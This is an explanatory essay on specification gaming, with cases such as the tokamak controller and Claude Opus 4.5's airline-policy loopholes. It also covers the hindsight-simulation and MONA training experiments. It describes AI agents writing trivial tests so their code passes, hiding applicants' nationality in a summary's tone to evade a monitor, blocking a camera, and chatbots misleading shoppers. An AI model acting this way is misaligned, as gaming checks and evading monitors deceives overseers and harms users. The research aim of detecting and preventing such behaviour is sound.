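Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about a similar disappointment with StarCraft II, a war game. Researchers were training agents to control small armies in battle. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's built-in AI then took over, and it fought fairly well.

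Watching a solution doesn't always reveal its fault, which may be invisible to the naked eye or to someone without the right training. Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that generated a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, and got one with a nearly perfect score. An oscilloscope showed that its frequency jumped about. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these signals happened to be stable over the two milliseconds in which the fitness function sampled the output. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground layers from the echoes of explosions, and were delighted with its high scores. A geologist then looked at the layouts and said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them.

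In all four cases, people based their early approval on a score and withdrew that approval after examining what the score was supposed to measure. They did not rely on the system's own description of its work. Such descriptions can be false, as when a program that wrote coding puzzles misled the model that labelled them.

### A strategy the physicists didn't want to see again

DeepMind, working with the Swiss Plasma Center, trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine extremely hot plasma for nuclear fusion research. The physicists at the centre had spent years refining conventional controllers and doubted that a neural network could match them.

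The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalls that the physicists looked at the results in awe because they had thought it wasn't possible. But the controller had done it partly with coils meant for a different purpose, and using them this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. An engineer would have known to avoid them. The training objective didn't penalize strain, so nothing discouraged their use.

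According to Riedmiller, the physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy but asked the team "please not to use it again" because they were afraid it would eventually break the machine. The team took the extra coils out of the network's control and retrained it, and the new version also kept the plasma stable.

The physicists understood the controller's strategy, had seen it work and were impressed by its ingenuity. They still didn't approve of running it, because it had a drawback that the designers had forgotten to include in the objective. The strategy was therefore an exploit under the definition that asks what designers would want if they understood it.

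Riedmiller sounds more pleased than the physicists. He calls it "really cool" that the system uses everything it can to get its reward, whether intended or not. Both groups helped set the task, so judging by enthusiasm would give two different designer verdicts. Their decision to take away the coils is a better guide to whether they approved of the solution.

Nobody measured how many runs the tokamak would have survived, so the physicists may have been too cautious. But the obvious way to find out was to keep straining an expensive machine until something broke. Hodjat's team could test every input at almost no expense, whereas the physicists had to rely on what they already knew about the machine, and one successful two-second run was weak evidence against that knowledge.

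### An upgrade for an airline customer

Written rules can leave out an intention, just as a reward can. In τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra, an AI model acts as a customer service agent and has to follow a company's policy. In one scenario, a distressed airline customer wants to change a basic economy booking, but the policy doesn't allow flight changes on such bookings. The expected response is to refuse.

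Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) described a benchmark task in which a customer wanted to change flights on a basic economy booking. The policy allowed flight changes only on other classes of ticket, but it let basic economy customers change cabin. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated it. Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and an example of the creative problem solving that customers had praised. Anthropic also acknowledged that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking.

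In the system card, a technical report on the same model, Anthropic described the behaviour less favourably, as exploiting loopholes in a way that conflicted with the policy's apparent intent and led to an outcome the policy "was designed to prevent". The system card also describes a second loophole, in which the model would cancel a booking and make a new one, reasoning that this didn't count as a modification. Anthropic thought that empathy seemed to drive the behaviour, and quoted the model's comment "This is heartbreaking" from its reasoning about a customer who had lost a relative.

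The two documents agree on what the model did, but one emphasises the policy's wording and the other its purpose. Neither gives the verdict of Sierra, which designed the task. Anthropic built the model and had an interest in presenting a failed test as a strength. Its praise is still useful evidence of how an informed observer can see the solution, and it deserves credit for also publishing the less flattering description.

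A real airline might accept some versions of the trick. It may forbid changes to cheap tickets because it wants people to pay more for flexibility, and a customer who upgrades and stays upgraded does pay more. But according to the system card, the model sometimes considered moving the customer back down afterwards, which would defeat that purpose. Nobody can be certain which versions are exploits without knowing why the airline has the rule.

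Anthropic also tried specifying that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This makes the case less worrying, because the model followed the intention once it was written down. It also shows how much the model's behavior depended on the wording, since the earlier policy had left it to infer the purpose.

Anthropic then wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks and submitted it to Sierra. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the corrected ones. The corrections dealt with several problems in the tasks and their grading, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, also gained about 15 points, so the whole increase can't be credited to clever solutions that the original had marked down.

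*SABER* (2025), a study of costly mistakes by AI agents, found contradictory booking policies in the airline section of the original τ-bench. If a policy contradicts itself, its text is a poor guide to what the designer wanted. Sierra has since accepted many of users' proposed fixes to the airline tasks, in a version that Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, dates to 18 March 2026. These fixes don't necessarily mean Sierra approves of the upgrade, since a designer can fix a loophole by either accepting the solution or forbidding it.

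### Which stories people collect

The main collections of these cases can't show how often the later verdict was right, because their compilers chose stories for being surprising and instructive and didn't try to get a representative sample. Lehman and colleagues appealed for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" selection. Dharna and colleagues gathered 16 of their 26 anecdotes first-hand and took the others from interviews, papers and other public accounts. Both groups tried to get the facts right, so the individual stories are probably accurate on the whole.

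The people telling these stories also believe their final verdict is correct. A team that wrongly came to see a faulty solution as brilliant would submit the story as a discovery, while a team that deleted a good solution as a bug would probably have no story to submit. Mistaken reversals are therefore likely to be mislabelled or missing, which will make the later verdict look more reliable than it is.

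A better estimate would need a record of every surprising result from a group of laboratories, including results that researchers dropped, and an independent check of each. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise. A survey would help estimate how common surprises are, but it would depend on self-reports and wouldn't establish whether anyone was right to change their mind.

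One of their own anecdotes nearly went unreported for this reason. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was working with simulated organisms that could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours but put the secreting organism at a disadvantage. When the researchers increased this disadvantage, most populations soon stopped secreting the substance, but some continued every time the experiment was repeated. Frénoy examined the genomes and found that the secretion genes overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other. He had never heard of overlapping genes and thought they were probably an uninteresting quirk of the software. When he presented the result at a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that genes overlap in nature too.

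## The case for trusting approval given after an explanation

Antoine Frénoy changed his mind about the overlapping genes because his colleagues told him a fact about biology. Nobody would distrust his new verdict for that reason, since the fact was true and bore directly on the question. People who trust approval given after an explanation see this as the normal way for a verdict to change. They would call a solution legitimate if a designer rejected it at first but accepted it after learning how it works, because the designer has come closer to meeting the condition "if they understood".

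### Surprise and familiarity

A designer's first reaction to a solution depends heavily on which solutions they have seen before. Move 37 looked bizarre to professionals trained on human games, but KataGo rates it as fairly ordinary, so the professionals' reaction mostly reflected their training.

Suppose a laboratory treated every solution as an exploit unless its designer approved it on sight. This rule would have correctly rejected Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking software, but it would also have rejected Babak Hodjat's multiplexer program, which is right on every possible input, and Mario Krenn's ten-dimensional entanglement. It would tend to reject the most useful results, because a machine is most useful when it finds something its designers couldn't have found themselves, and that is also when the result is most likely to look wrong to them. The verdict would also depend on what the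 designer had read. A physicist who knew Leonard Mandel's old experiment might have accepted Krenn's design at once, so one laboratory could accept a design that another rejected as an exploit.

Unfamiliarity is still some evidence against a solution. Feldt was right to be suspicious of near-perfect solutions that appeared almost immediately. But his suspicion came from what he knew about such results in general, and he rejected the software only after finding the overflow in the simulator. Once a designer has examined how a solution works, the strength of their initial suspicion hardly matters.

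### The designer's ends and the machine's means

Designers usually want a result and leave open how to reach it. Someone who asks a robot to carry a mug across a room has no particular route in mind, and DeepMind had no preference about whether AlphaGo played shoulder hits on the fifth line. When a designer objects to an odd method, they are often predicting that it will fail or do damage. An explanation can show that the prediction is wrong, and the designer can then approve the method without changing what they want.

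Bernard Williams gave philosophers their stock example of information that works like this. A man wants gin and is about to drink from a glass that actually contains petrol. As Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, telling him about the petrol corrects his belief about how to satisfy his desire for gin, without criticising or changing the desire itself. Hodjat's team made the opposite mistake, because they suspected that the AI's solution wasn't what they wanted, and testing showed that it was.

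Some designers care about means but forget to say so, as the fusion physicists did with the coils. That doesn't count against later judgement, because the physicists could object only after learning how the controller used the coils. Better information is as much a reason to trust later rejections as later approvals. Nearly everyone accepts the later verdict on the NetHack agent that reached the Oracle by hallucinating. If they accept it because the researchers knew more by then, a designer who comes to approve after learning more seems to deserve the same trust.

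However, a system that learns from approval is rewarded for winning its designer over, but not when the designer finds a fault. If the same system supplies the explanation, training may push it towards whichever facts produce approval. The NetHack researchers didn't face this danger because they watched the agent for themselves. Extra facts make a judgement more reliable on average, but only if nobody has selected them for their effect on the judge, as a salesman would. Frénoy's colleagues easily meet that condition.

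### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have long given informed wants more weight than actual ones in accounts of what is good for a person, because people often want things out of ignorance. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Many philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century and Richard Brandt in 1979, have therefore defined a person's good by what that person would want if informed, rather than by the simpler standard of whatever they actually want.

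Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives an unusually exact version. It pairs an actual person, A, with A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were about to step into A's position.

The question is what A+ would want for A, because the two have different needs. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person would not want to look it up, since they would already know.

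Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a familiar drink, milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this by introspection, and milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Lonnie's craving resembles a designer's first reaction in that it comes largely from familiarity and favours the worse option.

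According to Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, would choose clear liquids for him, but the choice isn't what makes them good. Similarly, an informed designer's approval seems to indicate that a solution serves the designer's aims, without making it so. The approval can be mistaken if the designer still lacks some of the relevant facts.

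David Enoch, whose criticism Sobel's article answers, questions why informed desires should have any special authority. He compares informing a person's desires to putting fresh batteries in a watch, which makes sense only because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. On this analogy, information could improve desires only if some things were already good whatever anyone wanted, and then the theory wouldn't need desires to explain what is good.

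Sobel replies that the independent facts are facts about what each option is like. He draws a comparison with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order. They don't need to know which flavour ought to win, because they are only trying to let the person taste each one properly. Someone who wants a thing they have misunderstood wants it as they falsely imagine it, and in a sense doesn't want the real thing.

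Probably the best reason to prefer a designer's later verdict is that it can be the first one about the actual solution. When Hodjat's team suspected a bug, they were doubting a program that got some inputs wrong, and EC-Star hadn't produced such a program. They first judged the actual program when they tested it.

A designer can use this reasoning without settling what makes a life go well. A definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, as crazy88 and the co-author note, but a method for finding out what someone values only has to be accurate enough. Approval given after an explanation only has to meet the lower standard, because its supporters can offer it as evidence of what the designer wanted.

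### When the information changes the judge

In 1995 Connie Rosati objected that a fully informed version of a person might be a different sort of person. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her informed self would need to empathise with her friends to understand fully how they feel. If she has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive self wants her to do. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to.

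Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of cheerful obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change character so completely between them that no settled personality would be left to prefer one. Sobel had similarly argued a year earlier that nobody can find out what each of several possible first kisses would be like, because after one, the rest would no longer be first.

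A possible remedy is to have the adviser live each life in turn, forget each one afterward, and regain all the memories at the end. According to crazy88 and a co-author, Sobel argued that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the procedure might drive the adviser insane.

Railton acknowledges part of the difficulty in a footnote, where he concedes that giving someone all this information may disturb their psychology and so alter what one is trying to observe. He thinks this calls for caution and for what he terms a "perturbation theory", but he doesn't regard it as grounds for scepticism, since merely asking people what they prefer also affects their preferences.

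Most engineers would probably say that this applies less than one might fear to a designer who has just heard an explanation, and Norlin's review supports that view.

Rosati's arguments apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options. They don't rule out accounts that require a person to know only what they are capable of knowing. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Learning that a program relies on the order of its rules doesn't change anyone's character. Hodjat's team wanted correct outputs both before and after they read the code.

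The objection is stronger when the explanation teaches someone to appreciate something. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. A fully informed David might love music and want the actual David to go. But if the actual David feels nothing for music, Zhuang doubts that this wish gives him any reason to go.

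Sobel is more accepting of such cases. He thinks a parent who tells a child "try it, you might like it" is making a fair appeal, because a person who would enjoy butter pecan ice cream on tasting it already has some connection to it. This is convincing for ice cream, where one spoonful reveals a taste the person already had, but less so if David would need two years of instruction, since the instruction might have created the taste.

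The client who grew to like a floor plan with no living room may have discovered that she never used living rooms, or she may have adapted to what she had. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their existing motivations. On that approach, a client who had hoped to acquire more adventurous tastes could welcome the change as something she wanted from the start. Without such a hope, her later approval would be poor evidence of what she had originally asked for.

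### Ratings after a simulated outcome

The technical argument for later approval comes from reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which Liang and colleagues train a chatbot on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues instead keep the actual outcome out of the reward.

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in where the state of the world, s, comes from:

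Foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

As before, z is the person's state of mind after the conversation and b is their belief about the world. The new symbols are w, the internal state of the world model (the program that simulates outcomes), and P, the world model's belief about the world. In the second formula, z still appears inside EU because what the chatbot said affects which television the person buys, but what it said no longer affects what the television turns out to be like.

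A made-up case shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose a customer who needs an 8K screen asks a chatbot about a television whose listing doesn't give the resolution, and that 30% of such televisions are 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot promises 8K, the customer becomes 95% confident and buys, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer doesn't buy, and the value is 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the promise. With hindsight, the promise leads to the same purchase, but the world model gives the television an 8K screen only 30% of the time, so the value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Admitting ignorance still scores 0, so training now favours the honest answer.

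The world model could be wrong. If it put the figure at 60%, the promise would score 0.2 and training would favour it again. But the chatbot can't raise its score by making the customer even more confident in the same television, because the customer's confidence has no effect on the simulated screen. When a language model does the simulating, Liang and colleagues suggest simply leaving the conversation out of its prompt to keep that confidence from influencing the simulation.

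Hindsight also has to reach far enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error when the evaluator sees only N steps into the future. The estimated difference in utility between two ways of behaving is then off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that shrinks later rewards, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 if N is 0 and less than 0.05 if N is 50. A short simulation can miss the harm entirely, just as two good seconds of plasma revealed nothing about long-term wear on the tokamak.

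### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated marketplace with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, the customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's price and eight features, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

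The chatbots were two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared the service at two shops. For each task the researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons, 10,000 of them for training.

The measure of real benefit runs from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when another cost $1,438 would score about 0.77 (1,438 ÷ 1,860).

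Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings with PPO, a method in which the model keeps producing new answers and receiving rewards for them. After training, its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average real benefit was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that failed their one requirement.

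With simulated outcomes, the average benefit rose to 0.18 and the rating was 0.41. DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, showed a similar difference, with −0.51 from immediate ratings and 0.18 from simulated outcomes. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

When Liang and colleagues had the chatbot's own small model simulate the outcomes, the average benefit under PPO was only slightly lower, at 0.12. This supports their claim that a mediocre world model can be good enough, at least for shopping, where the simulator does little more than check whether a product has a feature. Simulating ten years of wear on a new engine would be much harder.

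The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
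|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differed, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer either one. But first ratings were correlated with real benefit among people who used the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. Early approval seems to have been informative when the chatbot was reasonably honest.

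This is good evidence that people judge a service better once they know what they bought. It is weaker evidence about designers, because the experimenters gave each participant a requirement and then told them whether the product met it. Participants didn't have to work out what they wanted and couldn't change their minds about wanting 8K. The training also relied on a model's feedback. In a separate check, that feedback agreed with the majority of 30 people on all ten scenarios, which is encouraging but a small sample.

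In one example of the method failing, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, one at $950 and one at $770. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes told the customer that the $950 machine was the only one that qualified, and the customer bought it. The racks did adjust, so the customer would have had no complaint on seeing the outcome. This version of the training simulated only the product the customer bought, so it would not have revealed the cheaper machine.

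### Being shown an outcome and being given an argument

RLHS supports hindsight approval more directly than approval given after an explanation, because the evaluator sees a simulated outcome and nobody argues that it was good. The outcome doesn't depend on anything the chatbot said, which protects against overly optimistic claims. An explanation from the system that produced the solution isn't independent in this way.

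In Liang and colleagues' notation, a system's explanation changes z, the person's state of mind, just as a sales talk does. If the designer then approves because they expect the solution to work, their approval is a foresight value, no matter how much they have learned. The system could raise that value by accurately describing a good solution or by giving a rosy account of a bad one. Frénoy's colleagues had no stake in his approval of the simulated genomes, so what they told him was closer to an independent outcome than to a sales talk.

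Outcomes can't fully replace explanations, though. A shopper can see whether a screen is 8K by looking at it, but one success is weak evidence that a Go move or a propeller is good. The customer who was overcharged for a dishwasher needed somebody to mention the other one. If "understood" means knowing why a solution works, a designer can watch it succeed any number of times without understanding it.

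The idea of informed wants also appears in AI research. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if, among other things, they knew everything it knew and could "consider all the arguments". A designer listening to an AI system's explanation has usually heard only one argument, which the system chose. Like a juror who has heard only the prosecution, the designer may know more than before and still be further from the right judgment.

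## The case for using only approval given before the outcome

An AI system that learns from approval given after the outcome can earn that approval by doing good work or by making the outcome look good. The overseer may not be able to tell which happened. Some researchers would therefore reward each step only for how promising it looks before anyone knows the result. Even a brilliant explanation given after a surprising success would then have no effect on training.

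### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents that choose actions based on how their overseer would judge those actions. A goal-directed chess program looks for moves that lead to checkmate, whereas an approval-directed one looks for the move its overseer would rate most highly. *Abstract approval-direction* compares the two designs and has the approval-directed agent pick the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider that action good "upon reflection".

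One advantage is that the overseer judges actions, which is easier than judging all their possible consequences. Christiano also expected mistakes in the set-up to do less harm. If the overseer rates proposals carelessly, the agent becomes careless too, but it has no goal of its own to pursue against the overseer's wishes. The drawback is that the agent takes only actions that look good to both it and the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

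"Upon reflection" is ambiguous in much the same way as the condition "if they understood" in the definition of reward hacking. It doesn't specify whether the operator may reflect after seeing the result. Christiano did worry that very long reflection might change what a person cares about, and thought a few hours at a desk would be safer. Connie Rosati had raised a similar objection to fully informed advisers.

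### From ordinary reward to MONA

Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), in which the overseer approves actions without looking at their results. The agent is trained to maximize only the immediate reward for each action, and that reward includes the overseer's judgment of the action's likely long-term effects.

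In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j = i+1, …, T

The first term is the reward for the current step. The second is the expected total of all later rewards up to the final step T, with γ giving distant ones less weight. The second term lets an agent learn to make a move that earns nothing now but tends to lead to a reward later. This is how AlphaGo learned to value odd-looking moves and how the boat-racing agent learned to wait for its targets to reappear.

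Myopic training deletes the second term and leaves only r(sᵢ, aᵢ). An agent trained like this would usually be useless at anything that takes planning, so MONA adds a replacement:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

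Suppose an agent first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. It can write thorough tests or trivial ones, and a rater who checks only whether each test is correct gives both sets 0.9. The agent's program then passes 60% of the thorough tests, for a reward of 0.6, or all of the trivial ones, for a reward of 1. If γ is 1, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and the trivial ones with 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both sets with only the rater's 0.9, so it gives the agent no incentive to write trivial tests, even if the agent can foresee the higher reward later.

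MONA doesn't encourage this agent to produce thorough tests either. Unless the rater starts to reward thoroughness, training gives the agent no incentive to change its initial habits.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove the general point. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the reward that training assigns to the action. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. Under MONA the agent therefore still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the step, but none to set up a trick that brings reward at a later step.

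They illustrate this with an agent whose task is to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can email ransomware, but a scanner that checks outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developers then use ordinary training with a penalty for each alarm, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent would learn to compress the code only if doing so looked like a good idea to the overseer in advance, and there is no obvious reason why it would. MONA doesn't require the overseer to have thought of this trick.

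### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The team tested MONA on three small tasks, each built so that an agent could cheat by combining several steps. In each comparison, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The first task put the test-writing example into practice. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, and another copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The agent then wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. The model was already so good at these problems that training would have had little to improve, so the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer.

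The ordinary agent's tests became narrower before its cheating was obvious. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents did better on good tests the researchers had withheld.

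In the second task, the agent reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time, because the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent relying on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

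The ordinary agents did much better than that, and the monitor rarely flagged their summaries. They had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the agent's summary described the ratio of debt to income as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little disposable income the teacher had. Swapping nationalities across the data greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores, which confirmed that these agents were using nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change their scores.

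The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning it before this training.

Someone reviewing the ordinary agent afterwards would have seen nearly perfect decisions and summaries that didn't mention nationality, and would probably have been pleased with both. Only the swap, an independent check, revealed the fault.

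The third task was a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final rates from data that Farquhar's team had released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

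Farquhar's team also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the habit out of it, so MONA's success didn't depend on the agent never finding the trick. The approval in this game was unusually good, though, because the researchers first computed an ideal way to play and then scored each step by how well an ideal player would do from there. Real overseers rarely know the ideal way to do a task. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look several steps ahead to perform well, though there was still a range in which it performed well without cheating.

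In all three results, removing the incentive stopped the cheating, but the researchers knew exactly what the cheating would be. The results are weaker evidence about an agent doing months of research or running a company, where each step might be harder to judge than a single test or summary.

### What happened when approval came from outcomes

The most important experiment for the question of hindsight is a variation on the loan task. The training was still myopic, but instead of asking a model to rate the summary, the researchers gave it to a frozen copy of the model, one that training no longer altered, and had that copy make the loan decision. They used the score for that decision as the summary's approval.

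Even with this precaution, the agent again learned to put the nationality into the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to the tone in its decisions. Swapping the nationalities changed the decisions, as it had with ordinary training. The precaution looks sensible because the agent can't cooperate with its future self when a frozen copy makes the decision, and the overseer sees how the summary works out in practice instead of having to guess.

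The frozen copy was simply rejecting applicants who sounded risky, as most readers would, and had not learned any trick. A related analysis suggests that this tendency was easy to exploit. A frozen model given the ordinary agents' summaries initially did almost as well with them as the agents themselves did. The agents did clearly better only later in training, so they seem to have started with wording that would sway any similar reader and then developed a code that they could read better than others.

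Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. Their result supports the slightly narrower claim that this helps when the outcome score is flawed. The score in this task was wrong by design, since it rewarded decisions that the designers considered unfair, so any method that accurately passed it back to the summary would have encouraged cheating. In Go, where the outcome is exactly what the designers want, the same method would have been harmless.

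Still, designers usually don't know whether their measure of success has a flaw like this. The people who trained the NetHack agent trusted a faulty test of whether it had found the Oracle. If they had instead asked themselves in advance whether hunting for yellow molds was a good way to find the Oracle, they would probably have said no.

### Six ways to construct approval

An overseer can use more or less information about outcomes when approving a step. Farquhar and colleagues describe six arrangements, listed here roughly from safest to least safe. Move 37 is a useful test case because human experts couldn't see its point and the game eventually had a result.

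| Where the approval comes from | How an overseer would judge move 37 |
|---|---|
| The overseer's prediction of how they would finish the task themselves | Asks whether the move would help them win if they took over |
| The overseer's prediction of the step's value if the agent carries on | Asks whether the move looks useful to a player like AlphaGo |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Asks someone who understands Go better |
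| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | Plays the game out from that position and sees who wins |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Lets AlphaGo play the game out and sees who wins |
| The real outcome | Waits for the end of the game against Lee Sedol |

Most professionals in March 2016 would have rejected the move under either of the first two arrangements, but a strong enough engine would have accepted it, as KataGo later did. In the last row, the overseer is doing ordinary reinforcement learning, with all its incentives for the AI to cheat.

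Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer's own prediction of a step's value will often be the best basis for approval, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments. It is less restrictive than requiring overseers to see how they would finish the task themselves, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made or carried out.

They recommend prediction markets as a way to put more effort into foresight, but they also explain how a market could go wrong in the loan task. Traders who want to predict the agent's score might notice the nationality hidden in the summary's tone and bet on a high score. They would be right, and the overseer would reward the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well. A forecast made before the outcome can therefore have the same flaw as the outcome itself if the forecaster accurately predicts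 a bad measure. The overseer's protection is understanding why the step should help, and the timing of approval matters mainly because it forces them to rely on that understanding.

Simulations in which the overseer finishes the task prevent tricks that the overseer would never complete. But the agent may be able to nudge the overseer into completing one without realizing it, as happened with the frozen copy. If the agent finishes the task in the simulation, the simulation only keeps it from learning to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

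This ranking is mostly conjecture. Farquhar's team tested only a few of the arrangements and left it to others to find which best balances safety and creativity. Heath began this work in 2026 by replacing the ideal approval in the camera game with approval from simple trained classifiers. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

That is hard to interpret, because an agent that nearly always fails has few chances to cheat. Heath acknowledges this, and also that most of the results come from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, whereas the original agents trained for about a million. The classifiers also had an advantage that real overseers would lack. One of them learned to recognise cheating from labelled examples, but MONA is supposed to help when nobody can recognise it. Heath didn't test the simulated outcomes, so their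 place in the ranking still depends on the loan experiment and on argument.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues concede that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because humans hadn't foreseen its purpose. An agent could still play it by accident, but training would not reward the move for the win that followed, and professionals would have rated it poorly.

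A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer approves each step according to how well an expert would do if they took over right after it. Farquhar's team prove that an agent that always picks the best step by this standard will do at least as well as the expert. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the agent would act optimally. A MONA agent could also work faster than any human and consider more options. But it can't learn a plan whose merits the overseer can't see at any step.

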